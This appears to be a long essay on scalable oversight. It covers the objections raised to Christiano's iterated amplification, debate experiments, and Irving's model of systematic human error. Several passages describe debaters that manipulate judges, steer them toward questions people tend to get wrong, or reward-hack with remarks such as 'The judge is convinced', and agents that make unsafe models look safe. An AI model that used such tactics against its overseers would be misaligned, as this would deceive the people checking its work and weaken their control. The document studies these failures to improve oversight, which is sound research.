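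Another participant, zhukeepa, feared that judgment would become badly distorted as it passed through many well-meaning assistants with little feel for people. A company's founders, for instance, may want a successor who shares their taste but be unable to explain that taste to anyone who lacks it. Christiano replied that an assistant can recognise many dangerous decisions by simple signs, such as irreversibility or heavy use of resources. Even a crude system can tell that an agreement binding all its future behaviour is important, though judging whether the agreement is good may take great sophistication.

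This is a good answer for treaties and large purchases, where the system can stop and ask. It is less convincing for the many small decisions that do harm only because of who is involved. For example, blocking a phone number is free and takes a second to undo, but the sister may remember it for years.

In the same discussion, Saunders separated an agent's intentions from the results of its actions. He thought iterated amplification had to guarantee that the system never deliberately aims at bad outcomes, even in the worst case. But no reasoner with limited abilities can guarantee good results. In one of his examples, a user approves of robbing a bank by computer as long as it doesn't lead to jail. The AI tries to respect that condition but underestimates the police, and the user goes to prison and loses control of events.

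Saunders thought that judges who see a lot could be competent but might be turned against the user, while tightly restricted judges might keep their good intentions but not be competent. He did not know whether any input size in between would keep judges both competent and well-intentioned enough.

He had some hope because a copy sees little while it works, but its training can take as long as anyone likes. Experts could spend years writing a manual that warns of requests that are easy to misread once split up, and red teams could test the judges before they start. The approach then depends on whether a community of researchers with plenty of time could prepare the judges to find an ambiguity, which is easier than expecting one person to find it in 15 minutes. Saunders agreed that this looked hard and might fail. A manual can warn about sisters and weddings only if somebody thought of them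 beforehand, and Dai argued that people often know such things without being able to list them.

### Recognising a cat from a single pixel

Recognising a cat is another skill people can't explain. Christiano tried to reproduce it from tiny pieces in a game inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes Christiano's account of three rounds. Two debaters see a picture and make conflicting claims about it to a judge who cannot see it. One may say the picture shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears. If challenged, this debater makes a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. When the disagreement has narrowed to one pixel, the judge looks at that pixel.

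Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as fairly strong evidence that amplification could classify images, because a group could follow the chain of claims in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears to cats.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which each debater may reveal only one pixel in the whole game. Debaters can also draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Suppose the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar cannot admit this, and says that it is a blade of grass next to a dog. The honest debater answers that grass would continue above or below the spot, so a thin rectangle drawn there would have green at its top or bottom. The liar has to keep inventing explanations until one depends on the colour of a particular pixel, which the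 honest debater then reveals. A debater who could refute a false claim about a colour by revealing one pixel, but doesn't, in effect concedes the point.

Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once players knew how to play, but they played only informally and left formal tests for later. They also ran an experiment in which software took all three roles. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. When six pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, each arguing for a digit named in advance, the honest player won for 88.9 per cent of the images. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2 per cent of the time on random pixels, and the honest player won for 85.2 per cent of the images. The test was demanding for the honest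 player, who lost an image if the dishonest player succeeded with any of the nine wrong digits. When the dishonest player did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's success fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

These results show that a judge can learn much more from a well-chosen fragment than from a random one, even when an opponent chooses half the pixels. But the debaters saw the whole picture, and they decided what to argue about by using the skill that nobody can explain. In meta-execution, nobody sees the whole picture. A debate can narrow a million-pixel picture down to a single pixel by halving it about 20 times, while a group that doesn't know where to look may have to start from all million pixels and work upwards.

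The game also limits how much of the picture the judge sees, but it lets the debaters talk freely about it. The judge could therefore receive any of far more than the 10⁸ possible inputs that Christiano felt fairly safe with, and a persuasive, dishonest debater could use that freedom to manipulate the judge.

Revealing a pixel can end a disagreement about a cat, but not one about whether the user would mind offending a sister. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that a reader could accept debate for cats and dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, where people may hold on to a mistaken first reaction. They suggested choosing questions that people often answer with bias when unaided, and measuring whether two or three steps of debate reduce that bias.

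Even if a group can recover a skill in this way, it will not be using the human version of that skill. According to Saunders, the AI instead learns explicit methods of reasoning that people first have to work out. He listed this as a disadvantage, because one attraction of learning from people was that the system would also pick up their common sense.

### "Human transistors"

If people have to work out explicit methods anyway, it is unclear why the system needs people at all. Dai asked whether the copies would act as "human transistors", carrying out mechanical steps without using what they know. He thought researchers who could find a procedure for detecting ambiguity might as well program it into a computer.

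Christiano gave two answers. The more important one, in his view, was that a correct program may be far too slow. A program that plans by checking every sequence of 20 actions, with ten options at each step, must check 10²⁰ sequences. Iterated amplification could gradually train a fast model to imitate the result. His other answer was that a person who sees only small inputs can still do much more than hand-written code.

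Dai replied that the first answer still doesn't require a person. The program could take the judge's place at the start, and any other good way of approximating it would also work. Christiano agreed and put the chance of this scenario at about 50 per cent if iterated amplification works, the same as his estimate for an explicit core. He knew of no other approximation method likely to keep up with ordinary machine learning.

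Christiano illustrated the second answer by imagining that a copy is asked for facts that relate humans, age and the ocean. The copy might answer that young humans do not know how to swim in the ocean. Although the question is only a few words long, the answer draws on knowledge that nobody had to program. The copies are therefore more than transistors, and Dai's third step is too strong if it means that small pieces make all unspoken knowledge unavailable. The copies mainly lose the knowledge of how things fit together in a particular case. Christiano's answer is somewhat less persuasive now than in 2018, because language models can supply everyday facts of this kind in any quantity.

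### Learning from a correction

Dai also wondered how a group would learn from its mistakes. When an ordinary neural network translates a sentence badly, training calculates how much each part of the network contributed to the error and adjusts it. But the copies in a group are all the same judge, and training doesn't change that judge. A complaint that the translation was wrong also doesn't show which of perhaps millions of small answers caused the problem.

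Saunders proposed tracing the error backwards. Copies would start from the correct result, ask which smaller answer should have been different, and then repeat the question one level down. In his example, a group breaks a vase because it doesn't know that vases can break. It adds this fact to its stored knowledge, and the next copy that looks up vases takes more care. Dai objected that programmers who debug translation software rely on their own sense of whether a phrase sounds right, a sense these copies would lack.

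Christiano planned to add each failure to a store of experience and trust the group to use it well, rather than repair single steps. That works for the vase, because the next copy knows what to look up. A copy that misjudged the tone of "tu" would need to find earlier conversations with a similar mood, but it can no longer recognise a similar mood.

### A rival that reads whole sentences

These losses would matter less if everyone used equally small pieces. Dai pointed out that a competitor could take Christiano's method and use larger ones. That system would translate better and understand its users better, but it would be less secure. In Dai's view, iterated amplification could be safe or could match the best available performance, but not both. He thought Christiano would be "cheating" if he compared his system only with rivals that are not allowed to learn from people in this way.

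Christiano answered that he was trying to find safe versions of particular techniques, such as learning by trial and error, and did not promise to match everything a rival might do. A system that learns from people in large pieces uses a source that might corrupt it, and he thought each such source needs its own solution. He compared the problem to learning from an alien message. He conceded that this would count as an alignment problem under his own definition, but did not consider it especially important.

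The comparison with aliens understates how useful people are as a source. Today's translation systems learn from whole sentences and documents, so a fragment-based translator already has to compete with them. Christiano's standard was that the extra computation needed for safety should shrink towards zero, as a proportion of the total, as systems grow. Even a constant factor of ten would have made him pessimistic. A group that needs millions of questions to match what a fluent reader sees at a glance can meet this standard only if a trained model can learn to skip nearly all of them.

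Dai doubted that training would always allow this. A model can learn translation from paired sentences without learning any linguistics. A group that works in small steps may need to master linguistics first, and that could be harder for a model to learn than translation. Christiano accepted, as a general restriction on iterated amplification, that the pieces of a task must not be much harder to learn than the whole. Some skills may not meet that condition.

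Users would also notice a loss of capability sooner than a loss of security. Anyone can see within a minute that one assistant translates worse than another. Weaker security shows only when somebody attacks, and even then a successful attack might look like an ordinary answer. Developers who sell to the public would therefore be under pressure to use larger pieces, even if they agreed with Christiano about the risk.

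## Designing for judges who are sometimes wrong

Christiano wanted every small judgment to be safe. The alternative is to build a procedure that reaches the right result even if people answer some small questions wrongly and nobody knows which ones.

Most work on this idea concerns debate, the method used in the game with the cat and the single pixel. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers until they have narrowed their dispute to something small enough for a human judge to check.

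### The human as an oracle

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out a proposal of this kind. It treats the human judge as an oracle H, the computer science term for a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. H may answer the same question differently each time, because people are not perfectly consistent.

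On this view, debate is a shortcut for a much larger calculation. Like Christiano's tree of copies, the full calculation would ask people a vast number of small questions and combine their answers by a fixed rule. It is too large to run, so the debaters argue about what its result would be, and the judge answers only the few questions needed to settle the dispute. A debate can therefore be no better than the calculation it replaces, and if that calculation relies on wrong human answers, even a perfectly honest debate will reach the wrong result.

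Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution µ, which specifies how often each question comes up. The assumption covers only errors in unknown places, since developers can hopefully deal with errors in known places in other ways.

One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may pick any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of µ. Whenever the debate needs a human answer to one of those questions, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other.

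Suppose Alice argues that a dam is safe because its concrete is sound, its gates work and its foundations are dry, and each point rests on one human judgment. Bob changes the answer about the gates from "yes" to "no" and wins. Alice could add that a spillway would release the water if the gates failed, but Bob could then change the answer about the spillway too. To win, Alice needs enough separate support that her argument still holds whichever answers Bob changes within his limit.

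If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement holds up no matter which fraction ε of the questions are answered wrongly. If ε is at least as high as people's real error rate, that argument also holds up against their real mistakes, and Bob doesn't need to know where those mistakes are. A win for Alice therefore shows that the statement is true. A loss is much weaker evidence that it is false, because a true statement may have no argument that robust. This suits a judge who approves risky plans, because wrongly rejecting a good plan is better than wrongly approving a bad one.

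### Fifty questions out of a hundred million

Suppose there are 10⁸ equally common small questions, the number Christiano felt fairly safe with, and people answer 99.9 per cent of them correctly. They would still get 100,000 questions wrong, and a debate may need only 50 answers.

Fifty questions is a plausible number even for a very large problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge has to inspect at most log(*s*) + 3 bits of the debate. Fifty bits are enough for a circuit of about 140 trillion gates. The comparison is rough, because inspecting a bit of a debate is not quite the same as asking a person a question.

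If the 50 questions came up at random, people would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong. But the debaters influence which questions come up. A dishonest debater who knows people's weak spots could try to steer towards the bad questions, and would need only 50 of the 100,000. In Christiano's terms, restricting a question to the bad ones takes only about 10 bits of selection.

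Irving calls the questions that people normally receive the natural distribution, and the questions that trained debaters end up asking them the induced distribution. The two may differ greatly because training rewards debaters for reaching questions that help them win. The induced questions could be so strange that most of them fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. Developers can learn the induced distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural one. For both distributions, it is still an assumption that people are mostly right.

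Experiments with an AI judge show how training can lead a debater to exploit a judge's weak spots. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a debater that argued without an opponent learned tricks such as impersonation and remarks like "The judge is convinced". Adding a critic helped, and when the debater could also reply to it, training with a weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge but no reply.

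These numbers undermine the claim that small questions are safe because people nearly always answer them well. People's average accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to their accuracy on 50 questions that an opponent has selected. Christiano's fourth premise avoids this problem only because it allows no exceptions, at least for attacks. Irving's rule allows exceptions, but it also lets Bob overwrite every human answer in the debate, since 50 is far below 100,000. Alice can therefore win only if the argument could have drawn on many other questions instead.

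One way to achieve this is to prepare many versions of each question, pick some at random and take a vote. Bob then has to overwrite about half of a question's versions to sway the vote, so a question is secure only if its versions make up clearly more than 2ε of µ, which is 200,000 versions in this example. If a question has a million versions, Bob can overwrite at most 10 per cent of them, and a vote over 11 random versions goes wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time.

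Few questions about a particular dam have a million versions that differ in substance. Versions that differ only in wording share any mistake that comes from the reader's ignorance. If people got all million wrong, they would be wrong on 1 per cent of all questions, and the assumption about ε would be false.

A more cautious procedure would compare the induced questions with the natural ones and report uncertainty when they differ too much. This would protect the judge but leave unfamiliar problems unsolved, and those may be the ones people most need AI to help with.

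### How often people are wrong

Dai asked in the comments how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but for many important questions we have no correct answers to compare with the human ones.

Irving gave two replies. The first was that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers, and comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of ε. This requires knowing µ, which is hard. The second was that developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on some useful task, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

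The first reply works for mistakes that come from haste or lack of knowledge. It does not help with mistakes people still make after careful thought, such as the contradictory answers to the disease problem, because the larger team would probably make them too. The second reply sets ε without measuring how often people are wrong. If developers choose an ε of 0.1 per cent because the system is useless above that, people may still be wrong about 5 per cent of the questions.

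People's error rates can be very high on questions that have correct answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is deceptive. Groups of three, deciding by vote, were right 62.5 per cent of the time. Their 37.5 per cent error rate is not an estimate of ε for small questions, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that AI models also found hard, and many are far longer than anything a copy in meta-execution would see. But if ε were that high, the versions of a single question would have to make up more than 75 per cent of µ to be secure.

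Splitting the tasks did not solve the problem. In one condition, a model divided each task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The groups' overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 64.5 per cent, but on items that the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy was 21.8 per cent, compared with 36.2 per cent for people without help. The comparison does not establish cause, but a likely reason is that on the largest set of questions, the model had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of giving their own.

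Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought Irving's theory of human error was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and these mistakes tend to be fairly random, while manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. Irving's rule does allow for mistakes in a predictable direction, because Bob can choose the most damaging answers. But it treats ε as fixed, and a skilled manipulator could raise ε during the debate.

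### The halting-oracle analogy

Dai also wondered what kinds of questions have an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, and offered an analogy that suggests there may be few. In the analogy, the human is replaced with an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can do in every case. The distribution µ is uniform over programs, and the debate is about whether one program, T, stops.

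The oracle can answer the question, but Bob can overwrite its reply about T and about every program that bears on T, since these are a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice can then win only by proving the answer without the oracle. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy is and asked whether Bob chooses the set after seeing the question. Irving replied only about ε, but in the more detailed version of the protocol, Bob does see the question first.

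Human questions are more connected than arbitrary programs, so an argument about a dam can draw on general facts about water, steel and concrete. The analogy is still worrying for specialised subjects. Suppose 10,000 of the 10⁸ questions concern the ageing of one type of dam. That is only 0.01 per cent of the questions, and Bob can overwrite 0.1 per cent, so he could overwrite all of them. If developers defined µ to cover only these 10,000 questions, Bob could overwrite just ten. But they would have to know that people are 99.9 per cent accurate on this one subject, which is a much stronger assumption than the same accuracy across all questions.

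### A snapshot of Bob

Bob's choice is also difficult to put into practice. A complete list of the questions that Bob wants to overwrite would be far too long to use in a debate. Irving suggests replacing the list with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff:

1. Bob receives the question under debate.
2. The organisers save a copy of Bob in that state, which becomes Cliff.
3. They draw random questions from µ and ask Cliff which ones to overwrite, to check that Cliff stays within the limit.
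4. Alice and Bob debate. When they need a human answer, the organisers ask Cliff about the question, and Bob may set the answer if Cliff chooses to overwrite it.

The organisers reset Cliff after every question, so Cliff's choices cannot depend on how the debate unfolds. The check in the third step takes little effort. Out of 10,000 random questions, a Cliff that stays within a limit of 0.1 per cent will overwrite about ten, and one that exceeds the limit tenfold will overwrite about 100.

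The planning step is unsolved. Before the debate begins, Cliff has to work out which answers to overwrite without knowing which arguments Alice will use, and this could be very hard. Irving considered building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves from larger claims to smaller ones, but did not know how. Bob can't simply divide the limit between parts of the debate that depend on the same question. For example, he might receive one share for the dam's gates and another for its foundations, yet both may depend on whether a certain steel resists corrosion.

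Limits on computing power also weaken the guarantee. A realistic Bob can only choose sets of questions that have a reasonably short description, so an argument might survive everything Bob tries and still fail because of mistakes that follow no pattern he could describe. Irving expected some meaningful guarantee to still hold, but was not confident.

### Arguments that survive a few wrong steps

Later work has made more progress on a related requirement, that an argument should not depend too much on any single step. A debater can sometimes produce a false argument so tangled that an equally capable opponent cannot find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form of debate that prevents this when a problem can be split into parts so that small errors in the parts don't change the answer. Its guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

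*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for each individual question. In the debate, Alice splits a claim into smaller claims. Bob then either picks one of them to dispute further or shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once.

In one example, a claim about a subject counts as true if most of the 99 papers on it support the claim. Suppose the claim is false, so at most 49 papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, she is wrong about at least 17 of them, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice says that 50 do, she may be wrong about only one, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new rule lets Bob reject this second argument as too sensitive, because a single error may change its conclusion.

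The number of runs needed remains manageable when the smaller claims are split again. Three levels of 99 claims each produce 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of succeeding at each level, one run of the debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, and 200 runs catch it about 96 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues consider it natural to forbid sensitive arguments when the evidence rests on fuzzy human judgment. In the example, this rule can limit the damage from human mistakes. Suppose only 45 papers really support the claim. If a bare majority were enough, Alice could win with five papers that judges wrongly accept. If the rule requires a one-in-four chance at each level, she needs 66 papers, and so 21 such mistakes. However, the same rule also rejects a true claim with 60 supporting papers.

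With one AI system instead of two, the same kind of stability makes spot checks possible. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider calculations whose result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human answers they use are wrong. This fraction is measured over the questions the calculation actually asks, so nobody has to know the natural distribution. Suppose an AI reports the result of a calculation that uses 10,000 human answers, and the result would be the same despite any 100 errors. If the AI has falsified more than 100 answers, a random check of 300 will expose at least one about 95 per cent of the time. The full method must also verify that the AI asked the right questions.

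These theorems assume that the human answers are right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal work of this kind treats human judgments as the definition of what is correct. A spot check can therefore reveal that an AI misreported what a person would say, but not that the person would be mistaken.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better than theirs if it treats human judgment as a black box. Further progress would require knowing something about how people judge and where they go wrong.

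### Mistakes that people share

Two papers from the UK AI Security Institute, both co-authored by Irving, reach a similar view. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that AI training depends on human judgments at every stage, yet researchers have hardly examined how people make them. One of the five bottlenecks they list is biased and context-sensitive judgment. The others are disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise.

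In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that safety research done by AI agents could make a dangerous model look safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. This is Irving's worry about the induced distribution, applied to automated safety research.

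Correct findings can also mislead when somebody combines them badly. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting that a model secretly pursues its own goals, and all ten find nothing. If the studies are independent, such a model would pass all ten about once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and can detect nothing, it would pass about 10 per cent of the time. A judge who checks the studies one at a time would miss this shared risk. Bowkis and colleagues think existing forms of debate and amplification have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

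Experiments with human judges suggest that debate helps but leaves many mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two AI models. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, so they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time after a debate in which one side told the truth. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one assigned answer. The researchers had chosen participants so that about half began with a false belief, which partly explains the low initial accuracy.

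Debaters can also exploit how people read. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions, one side used more jargon, more words, logical fallacies or an early fact as an anchor. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique. Much as an attacker would, the researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI model.

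More judges can reduce such errors if the judges differ. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people's votes, weighted by confidence, were right 65.3 per cent of the time after the debate, compared with 45.8 per cent before it. They also tested panels of seven AI judges. When the judges were drawn from several models and given different backgrounds, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. When all seven were copies of one model, discussion did not help, and judges who held the correct minority view gave it up more often than mistaken judges corrected theirs. Security amplification also relies on copies of a single judge, so adding more copies would probably do little to reduce its errors.
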